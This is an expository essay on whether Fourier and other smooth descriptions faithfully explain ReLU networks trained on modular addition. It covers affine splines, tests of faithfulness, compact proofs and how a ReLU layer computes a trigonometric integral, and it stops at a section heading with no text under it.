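# Do Fourier and other smooth descriptions faithfully explain ReLU networks?

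## ReLU networks, Fourier descriptions and what it means to be faithful

An artificial neural network turns an input, written as a list of numbers, into an output by passing it through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function (the activation function) to the total. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network gives the right outputs. Because people don't choose these numbers by hand, they don't know in advance what procedure the network will use. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that procedure by examining the parts of trained networks.

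Several of the best-known explanations of neural networks use sines, cosines or other smooth functions, meaning functions without corners. But many of these networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. The graph of a ReLU has a corner, and a network of ReLUs computes a function made entirely of flat pieces. A smooth function can still approximate the network's output very closely, but people also want other things from an explanation, and a smooth one can get those wrong.

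### Flat pieces joined at kinks

A ReLU returns max(0, u), where u is the unit's preactivation, the number it computes just before applying the activation function. Positive numbers pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero. The unit is "on" when u is positive.

Take a network with one input x and three such units, with preactivations x, x − 1 and x − 2, and let the output be

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2).

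| Inputs | Units that are on | Output | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x from 0 to 1 | first | x | 1 | 0 |
| x from 1 to 2 | first and second | 2 − x | −1 | 2 |
| x above 2 | all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The graph is a tent with its peak at x = 1. Each unit puts one kink in the line, at the point where its preactivation crosses zero, and nothing bends anywhere else. (Above 2 all three units are on, and their contributions happen to cancel.)

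The tent and the smooth function (1 − cos πx)/2 agree exactly at x = 0, ½, 1, 1½ and 2. Between those points they differ by up to about 0.105, and at x = 3 the network outputs 0 while the cosine formula gives 1. Someone who tested only the five points where they agree would report a perfect fit, even though the network contains no cosine.

The same picture holds for any number of inputs and layers. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, proved that a ReLU network always equals

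f(x) = Σⱼ (Aⱼx + bⱼ) · 1{x ∈ Rⱼ}.

Here x is the list of input numbers, and the Rⱼ are finitely many regions that fill the input space. Aⱼ is a matrix of slopes and bⱼ is a list of intercepts. The indicator 1{x ∈ Rⱼ} equals 1 when x is in Rⱼ and 0 otherwise. So the function applies to each input the affine map (a linear map plus a constant) of the region containing it. Mathematicians call such a function an affine spline, and machine learning researchers call its regions linear regions.

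The theorem holds because a layer's weighted sums are affine, a ReLU is piecewise affine (it outputs either zero or its input), and composing piecewise-affine functions gives another piecewise-affine function. The theorem also covers leaky ReLUs, absolute values and the max-pooling steps of image networks. For a smooth activation function such as the sigmoid, a spline can only approximate the network, though as closely as one likes.

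*On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) describes how the regions form, starting with the first layer. Each unit in that layer has zero preactivation along a hyperplane (a line for two network inputs, a plane for three), and is on to one side of it and off on the other. Together, these hyperplanes partition the input space into regions. A unit in a later layer adds a boundary that bends wherever it crosses one from an earlier layer, because the unit's inputs change slope there.

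*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives a small example with two inputs. Three first-layer units divide the plane into seven regions, and one second-layer unit splits six of those in two, for a total of thirteen. The paper labels each region with a sign sequence, which is essentially a list of the units that are on inside it. Except for rare coincidences among the weights, no two regions have the same list.

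This description is exact, but it is too long. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs and the size of the network, and Gaines and Bi describe the full arrangement as intractable to compute for most networks. The density of regions around a particular input can still be estimated, and *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) does this. A list of a trillion affine maps would describe a network correctly, but it would explain the network only about as well as a list of its weights. A smooth description is one attempt at a shorter account, which may be possible because the maps aren't independent. Balestriero and colleagues point out that neighbouring pieces have to meet at their shared boundary, which tightly constrains how their maps can differ.

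### Addition on a clock face

Much of the evidence about smooth descriptions comes from a toy task called modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a modulus p. On a clock face p is 12, and 9 + 5 gives 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) with p = 113 on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. They recovered a procedure from the weights, which turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. Many later studies use the same task with different networks.

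The numbers usually enter in one-hot form. A one-hot vector for the number a is a list of p entries, all zero except for a 1 in position a. Multiplying a row of weights by such a vector simply picks out one weight. So each unit holds what amounts to two lookup tables, u for the first number and v for the second, and its preactivation on the pair (a, b) is one entry from each, added together. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, write out the formula for a network with one hidden layer. Leaving aside a constant for each answer, it is

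score of c = Σᵢ wᵢ(c) · ReLU(uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b)),

where i runs over the units and wᵢ(c) is the weight from unit i to answer c. The network computes one such score, or logit, for every possible answer, and the highest score wins.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) uses the modulus p = 97, so the two concatenated one-hot vectors form a point in a 194-dimensional space. The formula with regions and affine maps holds throughout this space, but the data occupy only 9,409 isolated points, one for each pair (a, b). The network never receives an input between these points, such as one halfway between "3" and "4". For these inputs, the partition matters only in determining whether uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b) is positive for each unit and pair.

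On the data, the partition reduces to a table of which units are on, with p² rows and one column per unit. Suppose p = 5 and both of a unit's lookup tables hold the values of cos(2πa/5), which are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The sum of the two looked-up values is positive for 13 of the 25 input pairs and negative for the other 12, so the unit's column has 13 "on" entries and 12 "off" entries.

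The data alone therefore can't determine whether the output is smooth or kinked, because both smooth and jagged curves pass through any finite set of points. The ReLU still matters at the step where the network clips uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b) at zero. Networks can also differ in the waveform of their lookup tables, which is the shape the entries trace over one period as the input a runs from 0 to p − 1. The entries may rise and fall gradually, like a cosine, or jump between two levels.

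### The discrete Fourier transform

A lookup table is a list of p numbers, and the discrete Fourier transform rewrites any such list as a sum of waves. For odd p,

g(x) = r₀ + Σₖ rₖ cos(2πkx/p + φₖ), with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

The frequency k is the number of times the wave repeats as x goes once round the clock face, the amplitude rₖ is the wave's height, and the phase φₖ is how far the wave is shifted. Waves at whole multiples of a basic frequency are called its harmonics.

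For p = 113, the Fourier transform turns 113 numbers into 113 new ones, two for each of the 56 waves plus the constant r₀. The original numbers can always be recovered from the new ones, so the transform is an invertible change of basis. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses it this way to rewrite a network's weight matrices as a fixed Fourier matrix times a matrix of coefficients.

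A full Fourier description is therefore always exact on the p points, whether the values come from a cosine, a square wave that jumps between +1 and −1, or 113 random numbers. So it is uninformative to say that a network's weights "are a sum of cosines". It is informative to find that a handful of cosines suffices. Nanda and colleagues found that their main model relied almost entirely on five key frequencies out of 56.

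The claim that a few waves are enough to describe a function can be wrong, and the most obvious reason is that the omitted terms matter. For example, a square wave has about 81 percent of its variance at its fundamental frequency, so the best one-wave description of it is a cosine at that frequency. This description leaves out the harmonics that produce the square wave's sharp jumps.

A subtler error is to read the steps between input and output off the formula. The logits may closely follow cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), and the textbook expansion of that expression involves products of cosines, but this doesn't show that the units multiply cosines. The formula also makes definite predictions for inputs that nobody has checked, and those predictions have no support, as with the tent at x = 3.

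*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network can solve the task using cosine tables. In its construction, each unit's two input tables are cosines of the same frequency with random phases, and the phase of its output weights is the sum of those two phases. The probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the number of units grows. But the proof does not show that trained ReLU networks work this way.

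### Checking an explanation

A faithful explanation matches a network's outputs, its intermediate steps, and its behaviour under interventions and on new inputs, all to within a stated tolerance. Explanations often meet some of these criteria but not others.

The easiest property to check is how well a description fits the data. This is usually measured by the share of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the squared errors to the squared deviations from the mean. Nanda and colleagues approximated the logits of their transformer with a weighted sum of five cosine terms and explained 95 percent of the variance. That is an impressive fit to about 1.4 million logits with only five fitted numbers, but a good fit alone does little to settle whether the description is faithful.

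One reason is that a component can account for little of the variance and still matter to the network's output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network trained to report two features of its input, one easy and one hard. The network generalised perfectly on both, but in the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one for around 5 percent. An analyst who kept only the largest components would have discarded the hard feature.

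In modular addition, too, describing each ReLU unit as a single wave would explain about 84 percent of its variance but miss the computation. When a plain cosine passes through a ReLU, about 84 percent of the output's variance is at the original frequency and about 15 percent is at double that frequency. In the networks that Yip and colleagues analyzed, the contributions at the original frequency roughly cancel when the next layer adds up the units, and the answer comes from the doubled frequency.

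A better fit can also favour the wrong formula. Yip and colleagues compared two formulas for the logits of their main model. The "clock" formula is a plain cosine of a + b − c, while the "pizza" formula multiplies that cosine by a factor that depends on a − b. The clock formula fitted the logits better, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. They then split the ReLU into two parts, using ReLU(u) = u/2 + |u|/2, and compared the formulas on the contribution of the absolute-value part alone. There the pizza formula reached 0.99 and the clock formula 0.85. The clock formula fitted the full logits better because smaller waves at other frequencies compensated where the main mechanism, which the pizza formula describes, was weak.

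Accuracy is an even less sensitive test. Swaroop replaced the input weights of a trained network with ideal cosines, and separately with ideal square waves, and the network got over 99.9 percent of answers right both times.

So we have to look at the steps in between, and preferably intervene on them. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 units in the ReLU layer with simple polynomials in sines and cosines, and the loss (the error score that training minimises) rose by only 3 percent. They also deleted the ten directions their account singles out from that layer's output, and the loss rose from nearly zero to 5.27, worse than random guessing. This is strong evidence that those directions matter.

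Some of their other replacements improved the network. Replacing the real logits with the five-cosine approximation reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. They took such improvements as support for the account, which seems fair if the question is how the network gets its answers right. But a copy that performs better than the original behaves differently from it, and anyone hoping to predict where the network goes wrong would need to study the 5 percent that the copy leaves out.

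Interventions can also fail to show whether a description is faithful. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that a network trained with ReLUs still works perfectly when researchers replace them with a range of other activation functions at test time. Correct answers after a replacement therefore don't show that the replacement matches the original step.

Testing a description on new inputs is a separate check of its faithfulness. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compares transformers trained on balanced brackets and code completion with simplified copies of them. The copies matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input but less well on new ones. The copy sometimes failed where the original generalised, but in other cases it generalised better. *Position* (2026) recommends testing on inputs that preserve the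 supposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could mimic it.

Passing this check doesn't guarantee passing the others. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) includes a study of 270 models that classify strings of brackets. Internal patterns predicted how a model would classify unfamiliar inputs even when the model's rule didn't rely on those patterns.

Plain modular addition offers little chance to test a formula on inputs it wasn't fitted to. The network isn't trained on the held-out pairs, but the analyst can list all p² pairs and fit the formula to every one. That test needs a different kind of input, such as sums of more than two numbers.

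### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to check explanations that weighs fit against brevity, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee something about its behaviour without trying every input. It consists of a program that computes a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The argument stays the same length however large the network is, so the length of the proof is roughly the amount of arithmetic the program performs.

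Two such programs require no understanding of the network. One returns 0, which is always a valid lower bound but a useless one. The other runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. An explanation is shown to be useful if a program based on it runs far faster than the second program and still returns a number close to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a joint test of accuracy and simplicity.

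In the version by Wu and colleagues, a program uses the explanation to build an idealised network. For each input, it calculates the idealised network's margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be right wherever the margin is larger than the greatest possible difference. A bad explanation makes the bound looser, but the bound remains valid.

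A compact proof has to assume that the parts of a network an explanation omits take the worst values possible, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. In an ordinary ablation, a researcher might instead set those parts to zero or to their average. Gross and colleagues tried the method on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. These transformers have only attention layers and no ReLUs, so the results are evidence about the method but not about smooth descriptions.

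| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force, no explanation | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| "Cubic" proof, using part of the explanation | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 |
| "Sub-cubic" proof, using all of it | 2²¹ | 0.702 |

The cubic proof lost less than five percentage points and reduced the arithmetic by a factor of about four million. The sub-cubic proof reduced the arithmetic further but lost many more percentage points, because it relied on simplifications that the real networks only approximately satisfy. Among sub-cubic proofs that rely on one particular simplification, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that came closer to satisfying it, as one would hope if the bound tracks faithfulness.

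For modular addition, we can compare both kinds of account by how long a proof they need and how tight a bound it gives. The full table of which units are on has p² rows, one for each pair of inputs, so a proof that checks every row is no shorter than brute force. A proof based on a Fourier account could be much shorter, but leaving out any wave loosens the bound.

Small unexplained errors in successive parts of a network may mostly cancel in practice, but a proof has to assume that they add up in the worst possible way unless someone can explain why they don't. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, and the worst-case error of their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the bound was useless. A loose bound can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that it is right but nobody can rule out the errors adding up.

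Wu and colleagues ran into this ambiguity when they used compact proofs to evaluate competing explanations of networks that compose permutations of five objects. Using their own explanation, they proved at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained, about three times faster than by brute force. They could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55 percent of networks, we can't tell from the missing guarantee alone whether the networks work differently or the proof's bound was too loose.

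## A ReLU layer that computes a trigonometric integral

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues gave the best-known Fourier account of a neural network. They could describe the inputs and outputs of their transformer's ReLU layer, but could not explain how the ReLUs turned one into the other. A year later, Yip and colleagues explained most of this step for a slightly simpler network. Their explanation depends on the corner in the ReLU's graph.

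### The algorithm and its missing step

The transformer of Nanda and colleagues has one attention layer, which mixes information from the two input numbers, followed by 512 ReLU units. Write ω for 2πk/p, the angle by which a wave of frequency k advances when the input goes up by one. The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues read from the weights then has four steps:

1. Look up cos ωa and sin ωa for the first number, and cos ωb and sin ωb for the second.
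2. Combine them into cos ω(a + b) and sin ω(a + b), using identities such as cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb.
3. For each possible answer c, form cos ω(a + b − c), which is largest when c is the right answer.
4. Add up the results for several frequencies.

The fourth step is there because a single cosine barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 14, with p = 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves clearly separates it from the right answer.

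The evidence for this account is strong at both the input and the output of the network. Only six frequencies had noticeable size in the lookup tables, and the later layers relied on five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five, reproduced the weights from the ReLU units to the logits with an error under 0.55 percent of their size. Along those directions, cos ω(a + b) or sin ω(a + b) explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the ReLU layer's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent.

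Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used different frequencies but showed the same pattern. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the depth and the amount of training data. The cosine formula usually explained at least 84 percent of the variance in the logits, but only 64 percent in one network trained on 80 percent of the pairs. It explained 71 to 74 percent in three networks trained with light dropout, which switches off random units during training.

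The hard part is the second step. The first is a table lookup, and the third and fourth need only weighted sums, which networks compute easily. The second step needs products, and a ReLU doesn't multiply. Attention supplied some of them: two of the four attention heads gave each number a weight that varied like a cosine of the input, then multiplied it by content that varied at the same frequency. But the ReLUs supplied products too. In Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), the write-up that preceded the paper, Nanda found this "very surprising" and described the details of the multiplication as "highly convoluted". A footnote offers a numerical fit:

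ReLU(0.5 + cos kx + cos ky) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos kx + 0.695 cos ky + 0.43 cos kx cos ky.

The last term is the product that the algorithm needs. The fit shows that this product is present but doesn't explain why. It is also only rough. When both cosines equal −1, the ReLU gives 0 but the formula gives −0.25. The polynomials that Nanda and colleagues later fitted to 433 of the units are the same kind of description. Short summaries tend to skip the ReLU step. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes the learned algorithm as "trigonometric identities implementing modular addition", which correctly describes the ReLU layer's inputs and outputs but leaves out the ReLUs.

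### What a ReLU does to a cosine

Suppose a unit's preactivation is cos t. The ReLU keeps the upper half of the wave and flattens the lower half to zero. Like any repeating function, the result is a sum of waves:

ReLU(cos t) = 1/π + (1/2) cos t + (2/(3π)) cos 2t − (2/(15π)) cos 4t + …

| Component | Amplitude | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| cos t (the original wave) | 0.500 | 84.1% |
| cos 2t (second harmonic) | 0.212 | 15.1% |
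| cos 4t | 0.042 | 0.6% |
| All higher harmonics | 0.018 or less each | 0.2% |

The second harmonic is the useful part, and it comes entirely from the corner. The ReLU is the sum of a linear half, u/2, and an absolute-value half, |u|/2. For u = cos t, the linear half gives only (1/2) cos t. The absolute-value half gives all the other terms, which are even harmonics because |cos t| repeats the same arch twice per turn. A unit that is on for every input never reaches its corner, so it produces no second harmonic. Nanda found a cluster of such units in the original transformer and wasn't sure what they were for.

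The constant and the first two harmonics account for 99.2 percent of the variance, but they don't reproduce the corner at t = 90°, where the unit switches off and the slope of its output jumps from −1 to 0. The smooth curve passes that point at a height of 0.106 with a slope of −1/2, then dips below zero, although a ReLU's output is never negative. The fit therefore approximates the size of the output very well but doesn't show which inputs turn the unit off.

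A squaring activation would give the second harmonic more than twice the amplitude that a ReLU does, and it would produce no other harmonics, since cos² t = 1/2 + (1/2) cos 2t. This is one reason that theoretical work on modular addition often replaces the ReLU with a square. Several ReLUs together can approximate a square. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) includes a construction in which eight ReLU units reproduce z² to within 1/49 for z between −1 and 1. Four of these approximate squares, plus a few linear terms, give the cosine and sine of a sum, so a network built this way would carry out the textbook identities almost literally.

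In the networks that Yip and colleagues studied, each unit instead produces a second harmonic mixed with a larger unwanted wave and several small ones. The unwanted waves cancel when the next layer adds up the units' outputs.

### Doubling the angle

Yip and colleagues fixed the attention weights at 1/2 for every input, so the ReLUs had to supply all the products. Their main network has p = 59, 512 ReLU units and four key frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22), and it gets every pair right. Each unit uses the same lookup table for both numbers. For most units a single frequency explains more than 96 percent of the variance of the preactivation, so the tables are close to cosines, although Swaroop found tables closer to square waves in another ReLU network. Apart from an overall scale, a unit with phase φ therefore has the preactivation

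cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ) = 2 cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ).

The sum a + b now appears, but at half the angle the algorithm needs and multiplied by a factor that is negative for about half of all pairs. If the output weights were applied directly to this wave, the result would have the wrong sign for those pairs.

The second harmonic solves both problems. It doubles the angle, giving cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ). A negative factor turns the wave upside down, which is the same as shifting it by half a turn. Doubling makes that a full turn, so the sign of the factor no longer matters and only its size, |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, remains.

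The harmonic also has a doubled phase, 2φ, which differs from unit to unit, so the output weights must match it for the units' contributions to reinforce the same answer. Yip and colleagues found that, at each unit's main frequency, the phase of the output weights is almost exactly twice the phase of the input table, with an R² above 0.99 at frequency 12. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports the same doubling in a plain network with one hidden layer and p = 23.

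With the phases matched, the second harmonic's contribution to the score of answer c is proportional to

cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ) · cos(ωc + 2φ) = (1/2) cos(ω(a + b − c)) + (1/2) cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ).

The first term is the wanted score. It doesn't depend on φ, so it grows with every unit added. The second term depends on φ, so it averages out over units whose phases are spread around the circle. The unwanted harmonics also average out, including the large one at the original frequency.

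That large wave cancels between units whose phases differ by half a turn. Two such units have opposite preactivations but equal output weights, because doubling half a turn gives a full turn. The part of the activation function that changes sign with its input therefore cancels between them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* supports this explanation with experiments that replace the ReLUs. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with |u|, u² or u⁴. It fell to about 4 percent, no better than guessing among 23 answers, with u or u³, which consist only of the part that cancels.

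So these weights require an activation function with an even part (a component that has the same value at u and −u), but not necessarily a corner. A ReLU's even part comes from its corner.

### From a sum to an integral

A sum over many units with phases all round the circle is close to an integral over the phase. Yip and colleagues worked out the integral exactly:

∫ ReLU[cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(ω(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

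The Fourier series above explains the 2/3. Only the second harmonic overlaps with cos(ωc + 2φ) over a full turn, and its amplitude of 2/(3π), multiplied by π, gives 2/3. With the factor in front restored, the units of one frequency together contribute a score proportional to

|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c)),

which is the "pizza" formula. The absolute value in it is a trace of the ReLU, since squaring units would give cos² there instead.

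A finite layer adds up a limited number of samples of the integrand, as numerical integration does. Each unit acts as one rectangle under the curve. The unit's phase determines where on the curve the rectangle's height is taken, and the strength of its weights determines the width. *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, a poster on the same work by Yip, Agrawal and Gross, compares this description with the alternative, a full list of the numbers that define one group of 44 units. The list gives three input numbers and an output weight for each unit, and nothing in it suggests that the units have a common purpose.

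A small example shows the error that the corner causes. If a + b and c are both 0, the integral is exactly 2/3. With six units spaced evenly round the circle, the unit at 0° contributes 1, the two at 60° on either side contribute −1/4 each, and the other three are off. The total is 1/2, and multiplying it by the width of a rectangle, π/3, gives 0.524, which is 21 percent too low.

| Evenly spaced ReLU units | Sum | Error relative to 2/3 |
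|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.524 | −21% |
| 12 | 0.715 | +7.3% |
| 24 | 0.678 | +1.7% |

Units with a squaring activation would make no error at any of these sizes. The ReLU's error comes entirely from its fourth and higher harmonics, which account for less than one percent of a single unit's variance. The error becomes negligible in a wide layer if the phases are well placed.

In the abstract of *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, Yip, Agrawal and Gross presented this account as overturning the idea that neurons are merely on-off switches. That seems right about the unit's role, since no unit here detects anything that by itself matters to the answer. But every unit still switches on and off as the inputs vary, and without that switching there would be no second harmonic to integrate.

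### Measured errors and guaranteed errors

To test the account, Yip and colleagues measured the difference between the sum over units and the integral on every input. They also derived a bound on this difference using only the weights.

The slope of the integrand never exceeds 2, so at a distance x from a unit's phase, the curve can differ from the height of that unit's rectangle by at most 2x. Adding up the largest possible discrepancy for each rectangle gives a bound on the total error, with a separate term for output phases that aren't exactly double the input phases. None of these quantities depends on a, b or c, so one pass over the units bounds the error for all 205,379 combinations of two inputs and an answer. The time needed grows only linearly with the number of units.

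Both figures concern the absolute-value half of the ReLU, because the linear half integrates to zero. They are fractions of the integral's average size, so a bound of 1 would be no better than assuming the layer outputs zero.

| Frequency | Measured error | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The measured errors show that the integral is a good description of the sum the layer computes. The bounds establish only part of this, but they do so without running the network. They also tighten as we understand more about the computation, as bounds from a compact proof should. The integrand repeats every half turn, and Yip and colleagues used that fact to overlap the two halves of the circle, which tightened the bounds from between 0.59 and 0.86 to the values in the table.

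They then repeated the analysis on 151 networks that differed only in their random seeds. In 100 of them, each unit's input table and output weights had the same main frequency, excluding units dominated by a constant. In 27 more, fewer than ten of the 512 units broke this pattern, and the remaining 24 networks did not fit it.

Even among the 100 networks that fitted, the other ingredients were less regular. The phase doubling held at every key frequency, with an R² above 0.9, in 78 of them. The 100 networks had 358 groups of units sharing a frequency in total, and all the measured errors were below 0.1 for 295 of these groups (82 percent). The median bound for those 295 groups was about 0.47 on the scale of the table, and nearly all the bounds were below 1. These results support Yip and colleagues' conclusion that the phenomenon appears in most trained networks. But only about half of the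 151 networks show the full pattern at every frequency, and nobody has worked out what the 24 exceptions do.

### Secondary frequencies

The pizza formula works poorly at a given frequency when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of that frequency's circle, because the factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| is then close to zero. With p = 59 the factor falls as low as 0.027, and that frequency gives the right answer almost no advantage. Other frequencies help, because a pair that is opposite at one frequency usually isn't at another. The trained networks also compensate in a second way.

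Each unit's lookup table contains a smaller second wave, and its frequency is nearly always double the main one. Units at frequency 12 have a second wave at 24. Units at 22 have one at 15, because on 59 points a wave of frequency 44 is indistinguishable from one of frequency 15. The phase of the second wave is twice the main phase plus half a turn, so it adds to the preactivation an amount proportional to

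−2 cos(ω(a − b)) · cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ).

This wave already has the full angle and the phase that matches the output weights, so the linear half of the ReLU can pass it to the logits without using the corner. Its contribution to the score of c is proportional to −cos(ω(a − b)) · cos(ω(a + b − c)). When a and b are opposite, cos(ω(a − b)) is close to −1, and the contribution raises the right answer's score where the main wave is weakest. When a equals b, the main wave is strongest and the second wave subtracts from it.

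Overall, this evens out the advantage across pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that the second contribution is a quarter as strong as the first, and let d = ω(a − b).

| d | Main wave alone | With the second wave |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 180° | 0.00 | 0.25 |

This is why the clock formula fits the full logits better than the pizza formula does, but fits the contribution of the absolute-value half worse. In the clock formula, the advantage is the same for every pair. Including the second wave makes this much more accurate, but keeping only the absolute-value half of the ReLU removes most of that correction.

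There is another way to see what the second wave does. By a standard identity,

cos(ω(a − b)) · cos(ω(a + b − c)) = (1/2) cos(ω(2a − c)) + (1/2) cos(ω(2b − c)).

The right-hand side raises the scores of two wrong answers, 2a and 2b, because it includes a factor that is larger when a is close to b. For 3 + 8, some of the score for 11 goes to 6 and 16. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* proves that an idealised network of squaring units, with every frequency present, has false peaks at exactly 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true one. The second wave has the opposite sign, so it cancels part of the increase in the scores of 2a and 2b.

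The weak spot comes from using one lookup table for both numbers. In the construction from *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, each unit has an independent phase for each input, so the factor that depends on a − b averages out over the units. A network with separate tables can therefore produce clock-like logits from ReLUs without a second wave.

### The gap between the error and the bound

The guaranteed error bounds in the main network are 11 to 16 times larger than the measured errors. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to cancellation, which they can see but can't compute efficiently. A rectangle that overshoots the curve on one side of its phase tends to undershoot on the other, and a crowded stretch of the circle can offset a sparse one next to it. The bound adds up all these errors as if they had the same sign.

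At frequency 12, the average gap between neighbouring phases is 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 units, and the standard deviation of the gaps is 0.049. For points placed at random on a circle, the standard deviation would be about equal to the mean, so the phases are hardly more evenly spaced than random points. Yet the trained network's error in approximating the integral is 5 percent, while 116 equally weighted units would typically have an error of about 20 percent with random phases and around 0.1 percent with perfectly even spacing. Training has evidently arranged the phases and widths in a way that reduces the error, but not by spacing the phases evenly.

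A likely explanation is that the units never had to be evenly spaced. For squaring units, the unwanted terms vanish whenever the averages of cos 2φ, sin 2φ, cos 4φ and sin 4φ over the units are zero, and many uneven arrangements achieve that. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports averages close to zero for φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ in its trained ReLU network. For ReLU units, the averages for higher multiples must also be small, but they matter less as the multiple increases because the ReLU's harmonics shrink quickly. The bound of Yip and colleagues assumes the worst case for every rectangle. We might be able to tighten it by computing the first few averages directly from the weights, with one pass over the units for each, and assuming the worst case only for the rest.

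Even a tighter bound on the integral wouldn't guarantee any of the network's answers. The bound leaves out the biases, the path that bypasses the ReLU layer, whatever the linear half contributes when a finite sum doesn't cancel exactly, and the secondary frequencies, which matter most for the pairs that the main wave handles worst. Yip and colleagues list most of these terms as future work.

The account also does not automatically apply to the transformer that started this line of work. In that model, the attention layer supplies some of the products to the ReLUs. Yip and colleagues held the attention fixed, which prevented this, and explained how a ReLU layer can double an angle alone. Their explanation does not cover how the original network divides the multiplication between attention and ReLUs. The polynomial fits of Nanda and colleagues describe the result of that division but do not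 derive it from the weights.

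## A ReLU network whose weights are closer to square waves than to cosines

The integral that explains Yip and colleagues' network relies on lookup tables that are close to cosines. Swaroop trained a different ReLU network on modular addition and found tables whose entries mostly take one of two values, one positive and one negative. A unit with such tables is easier to describe with logic than with trigonometry. The scores it helps produce still follow a cosine, so we can't tell which kind of table a network has from its average scores or its accuracy.

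### A solution made of cosines

The usual reference point is a set of weights that Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down by hand. The network has one hidden layer, and its units square their preactivations instead of applying a ReLU. Each unit has a frequency k, with ω = 2πk/p as before, and separate phases for its two input tables. Write A = ωa + φ₁ and B = ωb + φ₂. The tables hold cos A and cos B, and the output weight for answer c is cos(ωc + φ₃). Squaring the preactivation gives

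(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + (1/2) cos 2A + (1/2) cos 2B + cos(A − B) + cos(A + B).

Only the last term depends on the sum a + b. Gromov sets φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂ and otherwise chooses the phases at random, so that the last term times the output weight contributes (1/2) cos δ in every unit, where δ = ω(a + b − c). Everything else averages out over the units, as it does in the network of Yip and colleagues.

Gromov's solution uses all the frequencies. The sum of cos δ over them is (p − 1)/2 for the right answer, which is 48 when p = 97, and −1/2 for every wrong answer.

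Gradient descent found weights close to these. In Gromov's trained networks, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero. The networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer units than the handmade solution needed, because training can find phases that cancel better than random ones. A theorem by Morwani and colleagues, which Liu and Lu (2026) restate in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, also supports cosines. If a squaring network with at least 4(p − 1) units maximises the right answer's margin over the wrong ones, each of its tables is a single cosine, and the phases obey the sum rule.

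None of this covers ReLUs. Gromov found that the same cosine weights also worked with several other activation functions, including ReLUs, which needed more units, but had no proof of this. Even if these weights work in a ReLU network, training may produce different ones.

### Tables with two levels

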